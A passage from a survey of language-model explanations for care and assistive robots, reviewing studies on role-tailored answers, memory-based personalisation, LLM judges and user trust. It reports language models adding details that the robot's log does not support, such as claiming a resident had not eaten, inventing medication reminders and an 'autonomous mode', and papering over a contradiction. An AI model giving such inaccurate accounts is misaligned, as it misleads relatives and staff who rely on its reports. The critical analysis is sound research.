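For the third experiment, one of the researchers wrote an explanation for each question and role. Software then turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. The system's answers were 86% to 90% similar to the human text for the same role, and 76% to 79% similar to the texts for other roles. This fits the claim that the system adapts to the role, though the difference between "you" and "your father" could account for a good part of the gap.

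### Comparing the answers with the log

Galeas and colleagues write that their approach "maintains causal and factual accuracy", because the log supplies the facts and the language model only varies the wording. None of the three experiments tested this claim. When the researchers themselves reviewed the answers, they looked at pronouns, tone, and whether the system had recognised the role and the event.

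The printed answers don't support the claim. Of the twelve that used all three inputs, at least four contain something the text from the log doesn't support, and most participants preferred each of them.

| Who asked, and about what | Text from the log | What the answer claims | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, wandering | The robot was looking for a chance to start a task | It might remind the father about his medication | 86.67% |
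| Family, menu | Alberto had not ordered food | He "had not eaten yet" | 100% |
| Technician, menu | The robot asked Alberto for his choices | The robot "selected the menu for Alberto" | 70% |
| Technician, wandering | The robot was looking for a chance to start a task | It was "entering autonomous mode" | 76.67% |

A relative who hears about the medication reminder could reasonably conclude that the robot keeps an eye on the father's pills, and stop checking them. The answer does qualify the reminder with "perhaps", and the guess has some basis, since the robot can remind residents about activities in their agenda. The answer also describes the robot as having helped the father and moving around his room. In the log text, the request and "the user's need" aren't attributed to anyone, and the robot is in "a specified area", not in anyone's room. The room came from the relative's question,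 and the model repeated it as fact. The answer omits that the robot had notified a therapist, which most relatives would want to know. A version without the role included the notification, and 3.33% of participants chose that version.

Including the questioner's role in the prompt may lead the model to invent details. Of its answers about wandering, four of the six written with the role mention medication, compared with none of the six written without it. These are small numbers from a single event, but they suggest that when the model tailors an answer to a resident or relative, it fills in what a helpful care robot would plausibly be doing for that person.

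"He had not eaten yet" is a smaller error, and all thirty participants preferred the answer containing it. Not having ordered lunch is different from not having eaten, and a daughter whose father has diabetes might well call the home if told he had not eaten. The technician's answer about the menu contradicts itself by later saying that the robot prompted Alberto to choose, so a careful technician could work out what happened. The error in "autonomous mode" is harder to detect. Galeas and colleagues list the phrase as an example of language that suits technicians, but no such mode appears in the log text, and a technician could waste time looking for it.

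The similarity scores wouldn't reveal these errors, and the errors may raise the scores. In the model answer for relatives, the researcher wrote that the father "did not have lunch yet", so the slip about eating makes the system's answer more similar to it. For technicians, the researcher wrote "I selected the menu case for him", meaning that the robot had started its menu routine. Without the word "case", the sentence means that the robot chose the man's lunch.

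The three favourites did correctly say that Alberto had completed his therapy. Four of the other answers about the menu said that he had no therapy that day, although the robot had just finished a session with him. The error began in the dictionary, which has a single phrase for both having no therapy scheduled that day and having just completed it, so the model could choose the wrong meaning.

The dictionary can also be wrong. In *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot*, Galeas, Tudela and colleagues (2025) installed the same kind of system on a robot that follows a therapist while carrying medicine. The robot stops following because its battery is low and it considers the path unsafe, and the therapist asks why the path was unsafe. The log had recorded three people in view, but the dictionary phrase for an unsafe path referred to more than four. The language model received both statements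 and answered that there were three people, "exceeding the safety threshold", which hid the contradiction. The original wording, though clumsy, would have shown a technician that either the phrase or the rule needed correcting.

So the log provides reliable starting material, as long as the software that fills it in works properly. Errors can still enter when developers write phrases afterwards or when a language model uses those phrases. These errors are worse than leaving out a cause, because the listener ends up with a false belief and no noticeable gap to ask about.

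### What a check after rewriting could catch

The simplest check would compare the words of the finished answer with those of the text from step 5. It could flag "medication", "eaten" and "autonomous", which have no counterpart in that text. It would also flag harmless synonyms, and would probably miss "selected the menu for Alberto", because the source text includes a menu, a selection and Alberto but doesn't make explicit who does the selecting. A checker would have to establish who did what to catch that error.

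Word overlap is nevertheless a common way to measure whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an industrial robot arm that inspects the cases of computer drives with a human partner. The system compares two past runs of the task, and a language model shortens the comparison. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from about 1,789 words to 132, with a similarity of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the measure counts shared words regardless of order, so the score would have been the same if the model had swapped the two runs and called the slower one faster.

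Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, developed a more thorough check for software that estimates a person's risk of diabetes or stroke. A fixed record of each prediction holds the result, the person's data and how far each item pushed the estimate up or down. One language model plans a text for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, a second writes it, and a third compares it with the record. The third model looks for invented facts, effects that point the wrong way, claims about causes or diagnoses, medical advice, and language that doesn't suit the reader, and it can send a text back twice.

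In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons the software had predicted a stroke, though both had lowered the estimate. The reviewer gave the draft 2 out of 5 and told the writer to separate the factors that raised the estimate from those that lowered it. Every word in the list came from the record, so a vocabulary check would have missed this error, as it would the menu error.

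A reviewer of this sort would probably have caught all four errors in the table, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes. Musicco and colleagues chose one from a different model family than the writer to make a shared bias less likely. The reviewer also treats the record as true, so it could not have detected that "more than four" was wrong. It would also miss an accurate account of the wrong event, which could happen because Rasa needs only 30% confidence to select an event.

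Checking also takes time. The therapist's robot already took about six and a half seconds to transcribe a short question and generate the answer while its perception software was running. A reviewer would add to that, and so would each rejected draft. If time runs out, the robot could fall back on the joined text from step 5, which is awkward but contains nothing the model invented.

For the most important events, developers could also avoid rewriting by preparing every answer in advance. With 25 types of event and four roles, they would need about a hundred answers, and could add a few variants of each to reduce repetition. The work would be tedious, and combinations of causes would complicate it. But staff could read every sentence before the robot said it to anyone, which seems worth the dull prose for alarms, medication and falls.

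*Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* proposes training the system on people's preferences as another remedy for wrong explanations. The votes in the first experiment show why this is risky. All 30 participants chose "had not eaten yet", and 26 chose the medication reminders. Unless the people who judge the answers also compare them with the log, this training would teach the model to invent pleasant details.

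### A role for clinicians

Galeas and colleagues mention medical staff among the people who ask a robot questions in a home for older people, but their three roles are family, resident and technician. Their data apparently included a fourth role. They report training the role classifier on 160 questions, forty for each role, but three roles would account for only 120. *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* also has 160 questions but divides them among four roles, and the fourth is therapist.

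The therapist role is the closest to a clinician role among recent robot explainers, and it changes little except the tone. The language model's instructions call for technical, direct and detailed answers to technicians, "collaborative and empathetic" ones to therapists, and clear, friendly ones to residents. They don't cover relatives, although the classifier recognises them. A therapist asks the question in all three printed examples, but the answers contain nothing clinical. When asked why it had started following, the robot replied, "Because you, the therapist, instructed me to start following." Thirty people rated these answers, mostly highly, though some complained about the terminology. The paper reports the raters' age and sex, but not whether any of them were therapists.

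A therapist would want different facts as well as a different tone. In the answer to Alberto's relative, the robot "gave" him cognitive therapy, but the dictionary defines the underlying event as the robot offering him the chance to start. The difference may not matter to a relative, but it does matter to a therapist counting completed sessions. In the sample log, the same event also marks Alberto as no longer due for therapy that day. Apparently this would have happened even if he had walked away from the screen, and the therapist would be the person most likely to need to know.

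*From Dyad to Triad* (2026), a study of stroke rehabilitation, argues that work on explainable AI in healthcare has concentrated on helping clinicians make decisions, where an explanation justifies a recommendation. A patient practising a movement needs an explanation that helps them notice and correct a mistake, particularly if they are training at home without a therapist. Simplifying the clinician's text wouldn't meet this need, because it may not include what the patient should do differently.

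The system from Musicco and colleagues does include a clinician role. It gives clinicians the patient's measurements but deliberately leaves the raw values out of the patient's version. By a standard readability formula, the patient's version still requires about twelve years of schooling, compared with seventeen for the clinician's. When the same language model was only instructed to write for a patient, its text required nearly thirteen years, and a different model's text required about ten. The planning and reviewing therefore made the text only slightly easier to read than the instruction alone did, and the choice of language model mattered more.

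Three other language models ranked the texts from fourteen versions of the software, placing the full system first for clinicians and patients but simpler versions above it for data scientists. Musicco and colleagues also surveyed fifteen people. Five were medical specialists with at least three years of clinical experience, and the five "patients" were members of the public with no medical or technical background. All fifteen rated how well they understood the texts, but their understanding was not tested. The researchers did show the clinicians' texts to actual clinicians, which neither of the papers about the robots in Málaga reports doing.

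People in the same role can still need different explanations. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (2026), a position paper about robots that use language models, recommends adapting explanations to a person's current state as well as to their group, because elaborate explanations may not work for someone who is upset or overloaded. A daughter who has just heard about her mother's fall can probably take in much less than she could on last week's visit, though her role is the same. Two nurses on the same ward can also differ a great deal in how well they know the robot.

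### Who is asking, and who else can hear

Rasa guesses a person's role from how they talk. If someone says "my father Alberto", it classifies them as family, whether or not they are related to him. This is good enough for choosing pronouns and tone, but it would be a poor way to decide who may hear about Alberto's health. The experiment with 90 questions didn't test whether people could fool the system, and Rasa still got about one role in six wrong.

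At present, a wrong guess about the questioner's role changes only the style of the answer, because every role gets the same material from the log. This can expose a resident's health information even when the system identifies the role correctly. A technician who asks why the robot ran its therapy routine learns that Alberto had a cognitive therapy session that day, from which anyone could guess that he has memory problems. The technician only needs to know which conditions started the routine, and the answer could explain that without naming him.

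If the developers fixed this by giving each role different information, a wrong guess about the role would do more harm, since a visitor who happened to talk like a therapist would get the therapist's answer. The opposite mistake could be just as bad, for instance if a night nurse asked about a fall in everyday language and got the visitor's answer. A robot can reasonably guess a role to choose its wording, but it needs proof of the role before it discloses anything private.

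Galeas and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest electronic ID cards or badges to keep sensitive information from outsiders, and note that some visitors may not want the robot to identify them as family. Badges would work well for staff, who often wear them already. A visitor's badge could show that she is a resident's daughter, but the robot would also need a record of who her father is and whether he wants her to hear about his therapy. Someone would have to keep these permissions up to date for each resident. When a speaker says "I am Alberto", the robot could at least check his face against the database it already uses to recognise residents. Galeas and colleagues also propose using intonation, facial expression, clothing and age to help guess a person's role. Those clues might help with tone, but a stranger wearing a nurse's tunic could easily be mistaken for staff.

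Questions about other residents raise a privacy problem even when the robot knows who is asking. In the second experiment, a participant playing a resident asked why the robot had taken John's lunch order first. The robot asks for menu choices only when a resident has no therapy due, so a true answer might be that the questioner still had a session to do and John did not. That answer would reveal something about John's therapy as well as the questioner's. The robot could instead say, "I take orders from people as they become free," which is also true and does not mention John.

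The therapist's robot speaks its answers aloud and displays them on a screen on its torso. The screen helps people with poor hearing, but it also lets bystanders read the answers. Galeas and colleagues warn that a robot should not speak about a resident's cognitive or physical fitness, particularly in a common room, where it could embarrass or stigmatise the person. Yet in their own sample answer, the robot tells Alberto that it was time for his therapy session. This is a helpful reminder in his room, but at the lunch table it would reveal to his neighbours that he is in therapy.

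Checking a questioner's badge does not stop people nearby from overhearing the answer. The robot could send private answers to the questioner's phone or offer to answer somewhere quieter. It would have to respond in the same way to every question about a resident's care, because if it spoke freely about everyone except the people in therapy, its silence would reveal who they were.

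## Systems that adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows

A nurse who asks about the closed-door alarm for the fifth time doesn't need the explanation she got the first time. The software in Málaga would repeat it, because it chooses explanations using only her role and question. A robot could instead keep a record of what it has told each person and shorten later explanations accordingly. Two papers from 2025 apply this approach to the hospital patrol robot on which Room 102 is based. Their lead author, Ferran Gebellí, works at PAL Robotics, the Barcelona company that makes the robot.

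### Replaying two months of logs

*Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs* (Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a system that adapts a robot's explanations to the person asking. When someone asks a question, one language model summarises the robot's log for the past five minutes. Another identifies the topic, so that the software can fetch the behaviour rules developers wrote for that topic. A third writes a short profile of the person from their past questions, the answers they got and their use of the robot's app. The profile also notes long absences, such as two weeks without contact. A final model combines the summary, rules and profile into an explanation. The process takes four to five seconds.

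The logs came from a real ward, but the conversations did not. The researchers recorded the robot's main events for two months, along with which member of staff responded to each alarm. They then fast-forwarded the logs to chosen moments and asked questions on behalf of three simulated users:

- A user with almost no history asked why the robot had missed a standing patient, and got a long explanation.
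- An active user asked about the closed-door alarm twice, a week apart, and got a concise explanation the second time.
- A user who had dealt with the "robot blocked" alarm four times, and had asked about it, came back from more than a month's holiday. This user got a detailed explanation that referred to the earlier conversations.

With one example for each profile and no measurements, this shows only that the idea can work. It also has two weaknesses that would matter in Room 102. A summary of the last five minutes would leave out the scan, because the nurse found the patient twenty minutes after it. The profile also counts handling an alarm as experience with that alarm, but a nurse can move a linen trolley out of the robot's way four times without learning why the robot couldn't go round it.

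### A memory made of single facts

In their second paper, Gebellí and colleagues replace the profile with a list of concepts for each user. After every explanation, a language model writes short sentences stating what the user has learned from it, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". The software stores each sentence with the date and an embedding. If a new sentence is very similar to an old one, it replaces the old one.

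When the user asks another question, the software searches this list by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Many search systems return a fixed number of best matches, however poor those matches are. This one returns only concepts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, because a user who has never heard of a topic should have no matches at all.

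The software then estimates the probability that the user still remembers each concept it found. It uses the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who tested his own memory:

P = e^(−λt)

t is the time since the stored date, and λ sets how fast the memory fades. Gebellí and colleagues suggest different values of λ for younger and older adults, but their paper doesn't give the value they used.

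The software puts the estimate into words for the language model, for example that the user "very likely" knows a certain fact from a conversation a few days ago. It also weights the estimated probability by the similarity score and uses the result to choose one of four levels of detail: a complete explanation, a moderately short one, one or two sentences, or a single very short sentence.

Suppose the robot has told a nurse that it locates staff by their phones, and her new question has a similarity of 0.6 to this concept. For illustration, let λ be 0.02 per day and the four levels divide the range from 0 to 1 into quarters.

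| Time since she heard it | P | P × 0.6 | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | e^(−0.14) = 0.87 | 0.52 | One or two sentences |
| 1 month (30 days) | e^(−0.6) = 0.55 | 0.33 | Moderately short |

If λ were 0.1 instead, the weighted value would be 0.30 after a week, and she would get a moderately short explanation. After a month it would be 0.03, and she would get a complete one. Only a memory test with real nurses could show which value of λ suits them.

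The formula also simplifies how people learn. At t = 0 it gives P = 1, so the software treats everything the robot has told someone as learned, even if they only glanced at it. This makes the estimate too high. The formula also keeps λ the same however often the robot repeats a fact, which can make the estimate too low because people generally forget more slowly after each repetition.

### Searching with the question, the cause or the explanation

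Gebellí and colleagues tested three texts that the software could compare with the stored concepts. The first is the user's question, and the second is the robot context, a short text giving the causes and circumstances of the event. In both designs, a single language model then writes the tailored explanation. In the third design, one model writes a full explanation, the software searches the memory with that text, and a second model trims the explanation to suit what the user knows. If the search finds nothing, the user gets the full explanation.

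The researchers expected the two-stage design to work best because the stored concepts come from explanations, and a question doesn't reliably predict its explanation. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" may be that the apple was out of reach one day and that the camera didn't see it the next. The patrol robot can likewise stay silent because someone is with the patient or because staff have switched off the alarm, and a nurse who has heard only one of these reasons doesn't know the other.

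In each test, a simulated user asked about two topics and then, a week or a month later, asked about one of them again or about a third. The researchers ran each of these four cases 70 times with the patrol robot and 70 times with a humanoid kitchen assistant, drawing at random from seven topics per robot and three questions per topic. They tried similarity thresholds of 0, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. At 0, the software retrieves the whole memory whatever the query, so the two one-stage designs become the same.

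The baseline for each explanation was the one that a user with an empty memory would get, which averaged 509 characters. The table gives the average reduction in length from this baseline for most of the versions tested.

| Text used for the search | Threshold | Known, 1 week | New, 1 week | Known, 1 month | New, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or robot context | 0 | 66% | 65% | 60% | 54% |
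| Question | 0.45 | 35% | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Robot context | 0.45 | 46% | 26% | 40% | 21% |
| Robot context | 0.55 | 30% | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| Full explanation | 0 | 43% | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| Full explanation | 0.35 | 44% | 24% | 37% | 24% |
| Full explanation | 0.45 | 39% | 3% | 26% | 4% |
| Full explanation | 0.55 | 17% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

A good system should shorten explanations of topics the listener knows and leave explanations of new topics almost intact. With a threshold of 0, the one-stage version shortened both by about two thirds after a week. A nurse asking about the fallen-person alarm for the first time could miss most of the explanation because she had once asked about an overheated motor.

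The two-stage design with a threshold of 0.45 came closest to the aim, and Gebellí and colleagues consider it the best compromise. It was clearly ahead after a week, but after a month, searching with the robot context at 0.55 did about as well. At the recommended setting, 94% of the concepts retrieved after a week belonged to the right topic, but the software found only half of the concepts on that topic. Missing a concept is the safer kind of error, since the nurse merely hears something twice.

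The first stage of the two-stage design doesn't have to be a language model, so developers could instead use the plain sentences that the Málaga software builds from its causal log. They could also store the full first-stage explanation so that an investigator could later see what the second model removed. Running the second model takes extra computing time, though explanations took an average of 3.9 seconds across all the designs.

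A language model decides what to trim from the explanation, and the only safeguard is an instruction to keep the "core idea". Gebellí and colleagues present their work as a form of model reconciliation, but model reconciliation checks that the robot's decision makes sense to the listener after the explanation. Their system does not check whether the trimmed explanation is enough.

### What simulated users can show

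These tests counted a topic as "known" if the software had explained it once before. No person read that explanation, so the tests compare the length of the new text with the software's own record of what it had explained. This is a reasonable way to check whether length adapts, and it showed that several versions shortened nearly everything. But a version that always deleted the wrong half of the explanation could have produced the same percentages.

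Gebellí and colleagues read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful and correct about the root cause. They had expected this, because they gave the language model carefully selected information about each event. A nurse could still read a truthful explanation and not be able to predict when the robot will next stay silent. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study in which only some users get personalised explanations, to see whether these make the system easier to use without reducing understanding. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) describes the results of earlier comparisons between adaptive and non-adaptive explanations as ambiguous.

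A robot also has to find the right cause before it can tailor the explanation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) passes each question to whichever of several specialised explainers fits it best, such as one that uses a causal model. Across 180 variations of scenario and question on a home-assistance robot, this approach identified root causes better and included less incorrect information than the simpler designs tested alongside it.

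Mistakes about the causes of a robot's decisions matter more when the robot stores what it has already explained, because it stores the mistakes too. Suppose the robot wrongly tells a nurse that it checks which room her phone is in, and a later explanation includes the correction. A sentence and its denial often have similar embeddings, so the software could match the correction to the old error and trim it as something she already knows.

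### When the nurse has forgotten

Suppose the robot told the nurse three weeks ago that her phone can silence the alarm through a wall. She read this between two patients and has forgotten it. After the fall in Room 102, she asks why there was no alarm, and the software gives her a shortened explanation: "I held the alarm back because a nurse was near, as I explained a few weeks ago." She takes "near" to mean in the room and concludes that the robot is broken or that a colleague was there. Either way, she may spend the rest of the night next door to other frail patients with her phone in her pocket, where it could silence their alarms too.

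She can at least tell from the reference to an earlier conversation that there is more to know. Gebellí and colleagues instruct the model to add such references when several weeks have passed. But some people won't want to admit that they have forgotten, especially just after an accident.

Short reminders may also keep the software's estimate too high. If a reminder mentions the old concept, the model that lists what users have learned could record that concept again with that day's date. This would reset P to 1, and the next explanation could be even shorter. A nurse who understood the concept only once, or never, could keep getting reminders of it indefinitely.

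How much this matters depends on the fact left out. Let r be the cost of reading a sentence she already knows, and C the cost of leaving it out when she has forgotten it. Leaving it out is worthwhile only if

(1 − P) × C < r, or equivalently P > 1 − r/C

If C is five times r, P must be above 0.8 for the software to leave the fact out, which it could do for about eleven days with the illustrative λ of 0.02 per day. If C is a hundred times r, P must be above 0.99, and the software could leave the fact out for only half a day. So the software could reasonably shorten instructions for resetting the robot, but it should almost always repeat what can silence an alarm. The published design treats both kinds of fact alike. Developers could fix this by marking sentences that the second model must keep.

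The software could also look for signs of what the user remembers. Tutoring programs do this by tracking pupils' answers, but Gebellí and colleagues point out that asking staff for frequent feedback would interrupt their work. Their first paper offers a gentler option, in which the robot admits doubt with a phrase such as "I am not sure if you already know this". *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes software that estimates a listener's expertise, attentiveness and cooperativeness during the conversation and chooses its next explanation accordingly. Its developers had not yet tested it with users. Its approach suits a spoken exchange better than a phone message, which gives the software little information about the listener.

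Gebellí and colleagues note that if a robot explains something to Alice while Bob is present, it should also update its record of what Bob knows. But Bob may not have been listening. After an accident, a manager could use such a record to argue that a nurse knew about a fault, although it shows only that the robot had explained the fault within earshot of the nurse.

### Letting the reader choose the level

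A simpler approach is to offer fixed levels of detail and let people choose. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues do this for their industrial inspection robot with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts a robot uses and the relations between them. The robot stores facts as three-part statements, such as "Plan X – is cheaper than – Plan Y", and uses logical rules to derive further facts from them. People choose a level from 1 to 3, which determines how many of these facts go into a comparison of two runs of the task.

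Nobody has to guess what the reader remembers, and the facts at each level come from the robot's own records. The language model still has to shorten the raw text. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one human partner and compared all 153 possible pairs.

| Level | Raw text, average words | After the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 |

The raw text more than doubles in length from level 2 to level 3, but the shortened text grows by only about a quarter. When the researchers asked the model for an even shorter version, it averaged 63 words at level 2 and 61 at level 3. A reader who chose the most detailed level and then asked for this version would get no more text than one who had chosen level 2, and which details remained would depend on the language model.

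In the printed example, details disappear as the explanation gets shorter. The first shortened version describes Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical, but the even shorter version omits that Plan Y is atypical. It also gives Plan Y a "cost" of 3 without explaining that cost here means how often the robot was unsure and left an item for its human partner. A newcomer would probably think of money. The sentence is still easy to read and would score well on the Flesch formula that the researchers used, which considers only the length of words and sentences.

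For one pair, the model cut the text from 4,876 words to 941, but the result was even harder to read by the same formula. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recommend inspecting the output before use. They report that generation takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds, and haven't yet tested the explanations with users.

### Language models as judges

Word and syllable counts are quick to compute but crude, and tests with people are slow. Some researchers therefore have a language model rate explanations in place of human readers. Scheltinga's student thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compares such ratings with the views of 17 roboticists. Scheltinga simulated a robot that travels between waypoints and sometimes fails to reach one. A small language model, trained on 900 examples built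 from logs of these journeys, answered questions about each journey. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then rewrote every answer in six versions: short, medium and long, for experts and for non-experts.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama3-8B, rated the texts from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the tailored versions as better suited to their audience than the originals, except for short expert answers, which showed no clear gain. But the ratings differed widely between models. GPT-4o rated the short non-expert version's suitability for an expert at 2.7, Mistral-Large at 4.9 and Llama3-8B at 6.4. GPT-4o's ratings matched the intended audiences best, but it had also written the versions it rated and the answers used to train the smaller model. Scheltinga acknowledges that this probably influenced its ratings.

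The same circularity affects a later step. GPT-4o revised the weakest explanations using the judges' comments, and the same judges then raised the relevance score of the long non-expert version from 5.5 to 6.3. This increase shows that the revisions fit the judges' criteria better, but it does not show whether they help readers.

Each of the 17 roboticists compared the original answers to five questions with medium-length answers tailored to experts, which were about as long as the originals. They preferred the tailored answer in 60 of 85 comparisons and the original in 20, and had no preference in the other five. They rated the tailored answer significantly clearer for three of the five questions, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly for any question. For one question, opinion was almost evenly split, with some wanting more detail and others a shorter answer. They disagreed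 despite having similar training and reading the same log, so "expert" was too broad a category even for this group.

They also sometimes preferred padding. When the question was whether the robot had met any obstacles, the tailored answer ended by praising the robot's "adaptive navigation capabilities", although the robot had failed to reach one of its three waypoints. Twelve of the 17 preferred that answer. As in Málaga, asking people which answer they preferred did little to discourage claims that went beyond the log.

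The human ratings support the language-model judges' conclusions for only one version and one kind of reader. No human ratings support the judges' other conclusions, including that long explanations suit non-experts best, and no non-expert read any of the texts. Scheltinga cites earlier evidence that language models favour longer answers. The long non-expert explanations averaged 362 words, compared with 40 for the short ones.

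## Experiments on how people rate and use robot explanations

The roboticists in Scheltinga's study could compare each explanation with the log. But someone following a robot guide dog has only a few seconds to act on what the robot says and may be unable to see whether it is true.

### Following a robot guide dog

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with a rigid handle and a speaker. The robot led people along a hallway, past chairs and pedestrians, while a language model turned information from the robot's camera and route planner into remarks of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

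Twelve people took part. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each participant walked two paths under three conditions. After every walk they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales.

| Condition | Information behind each remark | Time between remarks | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
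| Obstacles only | One camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | One camera frame and the planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Frequent remarks | Four camera frames and the planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Participants rated the middle condition best. Its overall score was 0.48 points higher than that of frequent remarks, the only difference in overall scores that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.86, meaning that the average difference was 0.86 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. That is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve participants. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points for the 0.48-point difference, and the correction would widen it. The middle condition also scored higher than obstacles alone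 on satisfaction (d = 0.76) and higher than frequent remarks on trust (d = 0.78), but neither difference was significant after correction.

Young and colleagues conclude that explanations work best when they combine obstacles with the route. Their firmest result doesn't support this, because it comes from comparing two conditions that both included the route. Those conditions differed in how often the robot spoke and how many camera frames it used. Better evidence comes from one questionnaire item, on which participants rated explanations in the middle condition as more complete than explanations about obstacles alone. That difference was only just significant after correction.

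The preference for fewer remarks may also be mainly a preference of the sighted participants. They found the frequent remarks excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report feeling overloaded and liked hearing about an obstacle more than once. Sighted people who wear a mask for an experiment have little practice at getting around without sight. Two people are too few to establish what blind users prefer, but their comments are a good reason not to make the preferred pace the default for blind users.

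The robot occasionally gave a wrong explanation, such as announcing a turn that wasn't there. One masked participant noticed the mismatch and was less satisfied. The robot's obstacle detector also didn't recognise walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired trusted the robot more because it sounded definite. One said that it "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing". A confident tone is useful to someone who has to act at once, but this robot sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

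Trust and satisfaction scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.95), and Young and colleagues infer that better explanations are critical for trust. But the same people answered both questionnaires after the same walk, so a smooth trip or a generous rater would raise both scores. Participants didn't have to predict where the robot would turn, so the study can't show whether the explanations they liked best also prepared them best.

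### Warm words and sensor readings

A larger study tested people more like care home residents, though with a voice assistant instead of a robot. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) recruited 140 older adults in the United States, with an average age of 66. The participants watched illustrated scenes in which a box-like assistant called Robin gave reminders or emergency alerts to Arthur, an older man living alone, and then explained why.

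Each participant heard a warm, blunt, talkative or reserved version of Robin. Robin justified each message once with something Arthur had said earlier and once with current sensor readings. The facts were the same in all four versions. For example, when Robin reminded Arthur about the rubbish, the warm version ended with "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", and the blunt one with "so take it out now".

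People who heard the warm version gave higher ratings than those who heard the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust, reliance and satisfaction with the explanation. The effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. For trust it was 0.33, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the warm group would give a higher trust rating than one from the blunt group about two times in three. Warmth made no detectable difference to how intelligent Robin seemed. The talkative and reserved versions didn't differ overall on any measure.

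Sensor readings made no detectable difference to ratings of routine reminders, but in emergencies they raised satisfaction by 0.39 points, reliance by 0.36 and trust by 0.25 on five-point scales. Some participants liked being able to verify this evidence, while others worried about constant monitoring.

These results support explaining an urgent alert with what the sensors detect now, in respectful language. They also show that tone alone can change trust, which is a risk if the facts are wrong. Participants reported their reliance in a questionnaire about an assistant they had only watched, and they never had to tell a justified alert from a false one. Most already had experience with voice assistants, so the results may not hold for residents who have never used one. An accurate sensor reading also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The patient in Room 102 fell even though the reading of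 the distance to the nurse's phone was accurate and current.

### When people want an explanation

People would soon tire of a robot that explained everything. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, and reported the study in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

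Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, although Wang and colleagues say people were more than three times as likely to want one. If their analysis used the 1-to-5 surprise ratings unchanged, the published figures imply that 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow.

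Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. They gave 4.38 out of 5 to explanations that named the circumstances behind the action, such as a closed dishwasher door. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the score to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the action or the general goal scored below 1.6. This fits Miller's account of selective explanation, but people may also trust short explanations less. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), participants trusted route explanations more when they contained more information, even though they knew the shorter ones covered everything important.

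Wang and colleagues turned their findings into software. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that its user would expect next. If its next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. This simple method could work well in a kitchen, but the software never removes anything from the set, so a user who forgets an explanation won't get it again. It also responds only to actions, so it wouldn't explain a decision to withhold an alarm. In Room 102, nobody was surprised until the nurse found the patient on the floor, twenty minutes too late for an explanation to prevent the fall.

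### Liking an explanation and using it well

Many robot studies ask people to rate their own understanding, which people can misjudge. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), for instance, participants rated the statement "I understand how the robot makes decisions." *REX* (2024) reports that people trusted a robot more when it repaired its own failure and explained its reasoning, but this doesn't show whether they could have made the repair themselves. Explanations also don't reliably improve every rating. In *Explain yourself!* (2022), Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues had two simulated robots play a board game. Participants rated the one that explained its moves as livelier and more human-like, but no more competent or likeable.

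In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) measured which explanations people liked and how well they used them. Their participants, mostly university students, directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the software recommended a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommended turns were wrong.

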